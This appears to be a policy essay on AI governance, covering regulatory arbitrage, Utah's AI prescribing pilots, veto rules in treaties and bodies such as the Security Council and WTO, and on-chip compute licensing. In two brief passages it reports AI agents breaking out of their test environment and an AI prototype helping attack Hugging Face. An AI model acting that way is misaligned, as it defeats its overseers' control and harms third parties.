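| Twitter, data breach | 23 months | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, information for users | 32 months | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising | 55 months from the complaint | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook, transfers of data to the US | 33 months | None | €1.2 billion |

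The Board's intervention led to a higher fine in all four cases. In the advertising case it also overturned the substance of the draft, which had accepted Facebook's argument that users' contracts allowed it to use their data for personalised advertising.

Two complaints filed on the same day show the effect of the regulator fairly well, though the cases were not identical. On 25 May 2018 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints about forced consent against Google and Facebook. France could handle the Google case because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, and in January 2019 the French authority fined the company €50 million. The Facebook complaint went through Ireland and took until the end of 2022, about four years longer.

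The commission's defenders answer that its decisions must survive appeals by companies with excellent lawyers, and that it has imposed more than €4 billion in fines, more than any other authority. Both points are true, although the state has collected only a small part of the fines while appeals continue. The commission can also be quick. In August 2024 it went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. A year earlier, Google delayed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the commission said the company had not given it enough information.

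Lawmakers have since tried to fix the procedure. From April 2027, a regulation adopted in 2025 will give authorities 15 months to produce a draft decision in cross-border cases, extendable by 12 months. Ireland replaced its single commissioner with a panel of three, though it drew criticism in 2025 for appointing a former Meta lobbyist to the panel. Later EU laws instead have the European Commission supervise the largest online platforms directly and the AI Office supervise general-purpose models, so a frontier developer gains little by choosing Dublin over Paris.

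### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah openly offers companies temporary exemptions from state rules. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements that relax particular rules while a company tests a product. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from the start-up Doctronic could renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines used to treat chronic conditions. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

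The acne pilot goes further, because the AI issues new prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Nolla Health's system can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

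Supporters call this an experiment rather than a loophole, and the theory of arbitrage partly supports them. Medical rules in the United States generally follow the patient, so a company with Utah's permission still cannot prescribe to someone in Ohio. It gets access to about 3.5 million people and a record it can show other states. Unlike the residents of Southaven, the people who take the risk choose to use the service. Utah also set conditions in advance instead of sending a two-paragraph letter.

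The pilot's value as an experiment depends on what it can detect. If reviewers find no serious error among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (by the rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases). After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to 0.6%. That is probably acceptable for acne creams but would be a weak basis for letting an AI prescribe drugs that can kill, and a company may well cite the acne results when it seeks that permission. The American Medical Association has warned about prescribing without physicians' involvement, and its warning should be taken seriously even though its members have an obvious interest in the matter.

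Federal law limits what Utah can waive. The Food and Drug Administration can decide that a prescribing system is a medical device that needs its clearance, whatever the state has agreed to.

### Threats to leave and actual moves

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters or its training because of an AI safety law. Companies have warned that they or others might leave, and a few have withheld products.

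| Episode | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the draft AI Act, May 2023 | Sam Altman said it would cease operating in the EU if it could not comply | He said two days later that it had no plans to leave, and it has since opened several offices there |
| OpenAI and Italy's privacy regulator, spring 2023 | None | It blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks, then returned with changes |
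| OpenAI and SB 1047, August 2024 | Its letter said the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California | The governor vetoed the bill |
| Meta and EU rules, July 2024 | None beyond the announcement | It withheld new models that handle images from the EU |

The veto of SB 1047 is the hardest case to interpret. Governor Newsom's message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was thinking about the industry's location, but his stated objection was to something else. The threat to leave the state was not very credible because, as Wiener pointed out, the bill would have covered companies that did business in California wherever they were based.

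The one prominent departure had another cause. In July 2024 Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, citing a California law about schools and pupils' gender identity. A month later he supported SB 1047.

OpenAI came closest to using the threat of leaving against a regulator. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. OpenAI denied having any plan to leave. The following month, Altman wrote that he had told Attorney General Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued it. Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in thirteen months later.

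Under current state laws, a developer would gain little by moving. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state, so a company could escape it only by giving up its New York customers. Losing researchers who prefer to live in San Francisco would also hurt a developer far more than complying would.

Stricter rules could change this calculation. A licence required before training, or a limit on how capable an internal model may become, would apply to stages of development that customers never see, and might delay a developer by months. The Southaven case suggests that a company will go to considerable trouble to avoid such a delay. Data centres are already spreading to places with cheap power and willing investors, including the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners are building a large site. American export controls on advanced chips give Washington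 some control over such projects, but they do not restrict a move from California to Texas.

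## Vetoes in international agreements and what they mean for AI

Governments have a reason to agree on common rules because a company can choose to build its next data centre in Texas or the United Arab Emirates. Making an international agreement resembles making policy in Bosnia or Lebanon. Members that do not trust one another decide together, the strongest often have guaranteed seats or vetoes, and a proposal can fail even when most members support it.

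International vetoes differ from vetoes within Bosnia because international courts have less power and countries can leave agreements. Bosnia's Constitutional Court can annul an entity's law, but the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its authority, and nobody can force a powerful state to obey. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, whereas Republika Srpska has no lawful way to leave Bosnia on its own. International vetoes exist partly because countries can leave, and a country that expects to lose votes on vital matters may not join at all. When an international agreement fails, each government can still pass its own laws, so an international veto blocks less than a veto within Bosnia.

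International bodies differ in how they vote and, more importantly, in what happens when the members disagree.

| Decision | Rule | If the members do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 votes, with none of the five permanent members against | No binding measure |
| Conference on Disarmament | Consensus of 65 states | No treaty, and usually no talks |
| Faster cuts under the Montreal Protocol | Consensus if possible, otherwise a double majority | The existing cuts continue |
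| Stopping a challenge inspection for chemical weapons | Three-quarters of the council | The inspection goes ahead |
| Rejecting a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling | Consensus | The ruling takes effect |
| Appointing WTO appeal judges | Consensus | The seats stay empty |

### The Security Council and the Baruch Plan

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each block a resolution by voting against it. The great powers would not have accepted the UN without this veto. If the Council fails to act, the General Assembly can recommend measures but cannot order them. Abolishing the veto would require amending the UN Charter, and each of the five can also block an amendment.

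When its five permanent members agree, the UN Security Council can act faster than states can conclude a treaty. In 2004 it ordered every state to outlaw help for terrorists and other private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and no parliament had to ratify the decision. It could use the same method to require states to outlaw helping such groups build biological weapons with AI.

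In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the best-known attempt to remove a veto in order to control a dangerous technology. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, license safer activities, and inspect everywhere. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators.

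The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to keep the veto and reverse the order, so that countries would ban and destroy atomic bombs before agreeing on controls. The commission endorsed Baruch's plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

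Some American officials, including Dean Acheson, who had helped to prepare an earlier version of the plan, thought Baruch's demand about the veto needlessly provoked Moscow. The demand probably did not decide the outcome, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and the plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs until controls were in place. The order of steps would be just as awkward for AI, because the leading country would not want to open its laboratories before its rivals did, and a country that was behind would not want to stop before catching up.

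The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents the agency's inspections as an example of veto power over a dangerous technology, but this overstates what the agency can do. It can inspect a country's declared facilities and report what it finds, but only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto them.

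### Consensus in disarmament talks

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva takes all its decisions by consensus, including its programme of work. A member can therefore prevent talks on a subject before anyone has drafted a text, so nobody finds out what compromise might have been possible. The conference has not completed a treaty since the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. Pakistan has long blocked negotiations to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, because such a ban would leave India with a larger stock.

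In 1996 India blocked the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the nuclear test ban treaty, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it, so any one of them can still block it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, although its network of monitoring stations operates.

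Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human action, have followed a similar course. They began in 2014 under a convention on conventional weapons that also works by consensus. In 2019 the parties agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. In December 2024, 166 states backed a General Assembly resolution on further consultations, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. But Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to launch negotiations on a binding treaty on 24 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

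Countries that want to ban autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus-based talks, as countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Five European countries that border Russia or Belarus have recently left the landmine treaty, citing the Russian threat. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might still make such weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the states most likely to use them. The consensus rule keeps these states in the talks, but so far they have used it to prevent a treaty.

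### Treaties that avoid a single veto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can speed up the cuts for chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that this includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. Six months after formal notice, the new cuts bind every member, including those that voted against them. In practice the members have always reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably makes it harder to hold out for concessions.

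The parties used this procedure to move quickly. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of certain chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting gases. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. It also helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and the parties restricted trade with countries outside the treaty.

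An AI treaty could use the same method to update a threshold based on computing power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in two years, so a threshold would soon be out of date if every parliament had to approve each update. However, the Montreal procedure covers only changes to the limits on chemicals already listed. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

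Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can ask for a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of the whole council, or 31 votes, and neither the accusing nor the accused country takes part in the decision. An accused government therefore needs 31 other members on its side to block an inspection, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block a resolution with its own vote.

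No country has asked for a challenge inspection, partly because a state that demands one risks a retaliatory request and may have to reveal how it became suspicious. The rule may still deter cheating, but nobody can be sure an accused government would let the inspectors in. A similar rule for data centres would remove the council's ability to protect an ally, but a government would still have to be willing to request an inspection.

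The WTO's system for settling trade disputes worked well for two decades with a similar default. Before 1995 a country that lost a case could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. Since then a ruling has taken effect unless all members agree to reject it, including the country that won. But appointing the judges who hear appeals still requires consensus. The United States objected that the judges were exceeding their authority and blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the appeals body fell below the three judges needed to hear a case.

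A country that loses a World Trade Organization dispute can now appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal effect. The EU, China, Japan and others have set up an arbitration arrangement among themselves, but the United States has not joined it. The rule that made the adoption of rulings almost automatic still exists, but the United States disabled it by blocking the appointment of judges. An AI inspectorate would have the same weakness if its director or annual budget needed unanimous approval.

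### Where international coordination on AI stands

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Several AI initiatives with overlapping members now exist.

| Initiative | Who takes part | Who is absent or opposed | Binding? |
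|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, open for signature since September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States | China and Russia | Yes, for states that ratify it once it is in force |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created in August 2025 | Open to all UN members | The United States voted against the panel's membership | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at its launch | The United States and China | No |
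| US–China channel for AI incidents, agreed in September 2026 | Two governments | Everyone else | A political commitment |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 18 leaders and 11 AI companies' leaders by 23 November | The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the launch | No |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires parties to ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments have more freedom in how they deal with private companies and can exempt national security. The treaty also excludes most research on unreleased systems, so it would probably not have covered the OpenAI prototype that helped attack Hugging Face.

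The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Bosnia's signature, like the American one, commits the country to little until its parliament acts. Any amendment needs every party's acceptance, so the treaty could become harder to change as more parties join, as in Scharpf's joint-decision trap. The Montreal Protocol's rule for adjustments would have avoided this for at least the technical provisions.

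The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members, who assess evidence but do not recommend particular policies. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against. A majority can create a body like this over American opposition because it has no power over American companies. The panel has still been useful. In September it published an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, giving every government the same evidence.

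The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never been in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The dialogue lets these countries state their views but gives them no vote on what a developer in California does.

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired it, wanted common rules. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Britain said it would use its leadership of the G20 to seek a single set of global standards in 2027. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed any new global governance structure. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, China's ambassador warned against rival technology blocs, and Russia's representative said that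 governments should set controls nationally and that international dialogue should rest on consensus. The five permanent members were therefore far from agreeing on a binding resolution.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Yet that same week his government agreed with China to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The deal is narrow and China's statement gave few details, but it involves the two governments whose consent matters most. Talks between two rivals also have fewer veto players than a meeting of 193 states, although the two may be further apart than many of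 the others.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) takes the more ambitious approach. It calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. It leaves open whether that institution could order anything once the states had met.

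The Paris Call is more detailed. Its text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments and companies to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing findings that are not sensitive. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use", stages that the Council of Europe treaty and the EU's AI Act largely leave out. But outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate", and governments promise only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc (2026) also points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that there are no shared limits on risk.

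OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, although the US government did not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, so the United States chose not to sign. Including companies directly helps because the US government cannot veto a promise that an American company makes about its own conduct. But a company can also abandon its promise without having to leave a treaty.

President Macron has suggested making acceptance of the Call's principles a condition of market access. That would give reluctant companies a reason to join, much as trade restrictions did under the Montreal Protocol. The EU could apply such a condition without American or Chinese agreement, but Washington might retaliate with tariffs. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, has called for a narrower condition of sale that would let a government buying access to a model cut it off in an emergency. Barbados has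 little bargaining power alone, but an agreement among many small buyers could make the demand harder to refuse.

Mottley was speaking at a summit that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres used the summit to urge states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The framework would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and help for countries that lack the means to apply them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan. A year is very short for a negotiation that needs every government's agreement, but it is enough time to agree on a voluntary text or for a smaller group to begin.

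### Making training depend on several governments

Some researchers want international control over the computing power that companies use to train models. Ansari summarises several designs, including an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty on the supply of advanced chips, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would use licences and caps on computation. Under such controls, a training run would need permission, possibly from several governments.

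One proposed design would put thousands of small security blocks on each AI chip. Each block would check a digitally signed licence, add an allowance of computation, and count it down as the chip worked. The chip would stop when the allowance reached zero. According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. If the licence required signatures from three out of five governments, no government could authorise a training run alone. Training would stop if the governments failed to agree, whereas today it can continue.

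A voting rule has very different effects depending on whether governments vote to permit a run or to stop one. Suppose, as in the earlier model of approvals in series and in parallel, that five governments judge independently and each recognises a dangerous run nine times in ten.

| Governments that must agree | Dangerous run starts if they vote on permission | Dangerous run continues if they vote on a stop order |
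|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% |

Requiring unanimity is therefore a strong safeguard when states are deciding whether to permit an activity, but a poor one when they are deciding whether to stop it. The Security Council's rule would do no better than the first row of the table's last column, because any of the five permanent members could veto an order against a company based in one of their countries.

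Requiring unanimous permission also stops useful work. If each of five governments independently approves 80% of safe runs, all five approve only 33% of them. If any three approvals are enough, 94% go ahead. Majority rule looks much better on these figures, but a great power would have to accept that other governments could stop its companies' runs or approve a rival's run against its wishes. Baruch's plan met the same objection.

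Rivalry between states further reduces the share of safe runs that go ahead. If the United States and China must both approve an American run, and each independently approves 80% of safe runs, 64% go ahead. If China also refuses half of the runs it considers safe in order to slow an American company, only 32% do. Washington could do the same to Chinese companies, and the two might then trade permissions, approving each other's dangerous runs as well as safe ones. Governments could make approval less political by agreeing on safety conditions in advance and letting inspectors decide whether a run met them, with a large majority needed to overrule the inspectors.

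The table also assumes that the governments judge independently, which they could not do if they all relied on the developer's tests. But if each government ran its own tests, developers would have to give sensitive information to foreign governments that want to compete with them.

The technology is not ready either. Ansari rates 20 possible mechanisms and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. On-chip metering could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which is slow given how quickly AI has advanced. Even then, chips without the controls would remain in use, and another country could learn to make its own chips. Existing tools can help sooner, because cloud companies keep records of computing use and large training runs draw a lot of power. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative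 settings, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who try to hide their training.

Ansari argues that the controls need only show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than resist every attack. This standard is reasonable if other governments would respond to such evidence. It does less to prevent a single catastrophic run, which might finish before they agreed what to do.

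States may already have a cruder veto over each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers can threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to gain AI dominance, first by cyberattack and if necessary by attacking its data centres. They call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction". It needs no treaty, but a government would have to detect a dangerous project in time, and a successful training run is harder to recognise than a missile launch. The government would also have to judge correctly how far it could go without starting a war.

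### One institution or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares a single international body with many overlapping ones, using the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. A central body may have more political authority and avoid duplicated work. It also makes participation easier for small countries, which can send one good delegation to one place but cannot staff a dozen negotiations. However, a central body takes years to set up, may adapt slowly, and can have a single failure that affects everything it governs. A broad membership may also agree only on shallow obligations.

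Companies and governments can choose whichever of several forums suits them best. This can weaken rules, but it also offers a way around a veto, as when Australia took the nuclear test ban treaty to the UN General Assembly. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could help with a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation. The fate of the WTO's appeals body supports their warning that central institutions can be brittle, although WTO members did create a partial substitute.

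AI governance is already polycentric, meaning that it has many independent centres of authority, and it is not very orderly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were unsure which standards and frameworks to follow. It recommends interoperability, meaning that countries deliberately make their rules overlap so that work done to satisfy one regulator also counts with another. Google's charitable arm paid for the research, and a large company stands to gain from fewer separate requirements, but small companies probably gain more.

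The table of approvals suggests that having many bodies helps with detecting danger, and also with stopping a dangerous model, provided that each body has real authority over it and wrongful stops do not do too much harm. Letting any one of many bodies give permission is risky, because a developer could go to the most lenient one. In the example above, 41% of dangerous runs would start if any of five bodies could license them. A world licensing system would therefore need either a single licensing body or a rule requiring licences from several, while testing and incident reporting could remain spread among many institutes.

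Even incident reporting requires someone to make the information comparable. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A narrow agreement avoids many vetoes, but the Biological Weapons Convention already provides most of that ban. The convention has no inspectorate, so AI would strengthen the case for verification more than the case for new prohibitions.

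### Ratification at home

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments, and each must then win approval at home from a parliament, a party or powerful interest groups. Putnam calls the agreements that would win this approval a country's win-set. Two countries can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

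Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 again measures how strictly an AI agreement controls training. The United States could ratify anything from 1 to 5, and China anything from 3 to 8, so a deal is possible between 3 and 5. If American senators refused anything above 3, the only possible deal would be at 3. If the American president preferred weak controls, the senators' refusal would help him, because he could truthfully tell China that the Senate would not ratify anything stricter. If the senators refused anything above 2, no deal would be possible. Domestic vetoes can therefore strengthen a negotiator up to the point where they make agreement impossible.

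The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it. Overriding a veto takes the same share of votes, so Democrats would need about as many Republican votes for a treaty, and they would first need a president willing to sign it. Foreign governments negotiating with Belgium may have to bargain with a region as well as the national government, as Wallonia's dispute over the trade agreement with Canada showed.

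Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks an agreement because it wants to, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the agreement ratified. A rival may find it hard to tell the two apart. If Washington agreed to limit AI training and the Senate then refused to ratify the agreement, Beijing might suspect that the Americans had never meant to comply. It might also hesitate to disclose anything about its own laboratories until the Senate had voted.

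Presidents can avoid the Senate by making executive agreements, which are quicker but easier to undo. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump withdrew the United States, Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the first day of his next term. A licensing system for AI chips would have to outlast several such changes, because it would take most of a decade to build. The incident channel with China doesn't need ratification, so it can start much sooner, but either leader can end it alone.
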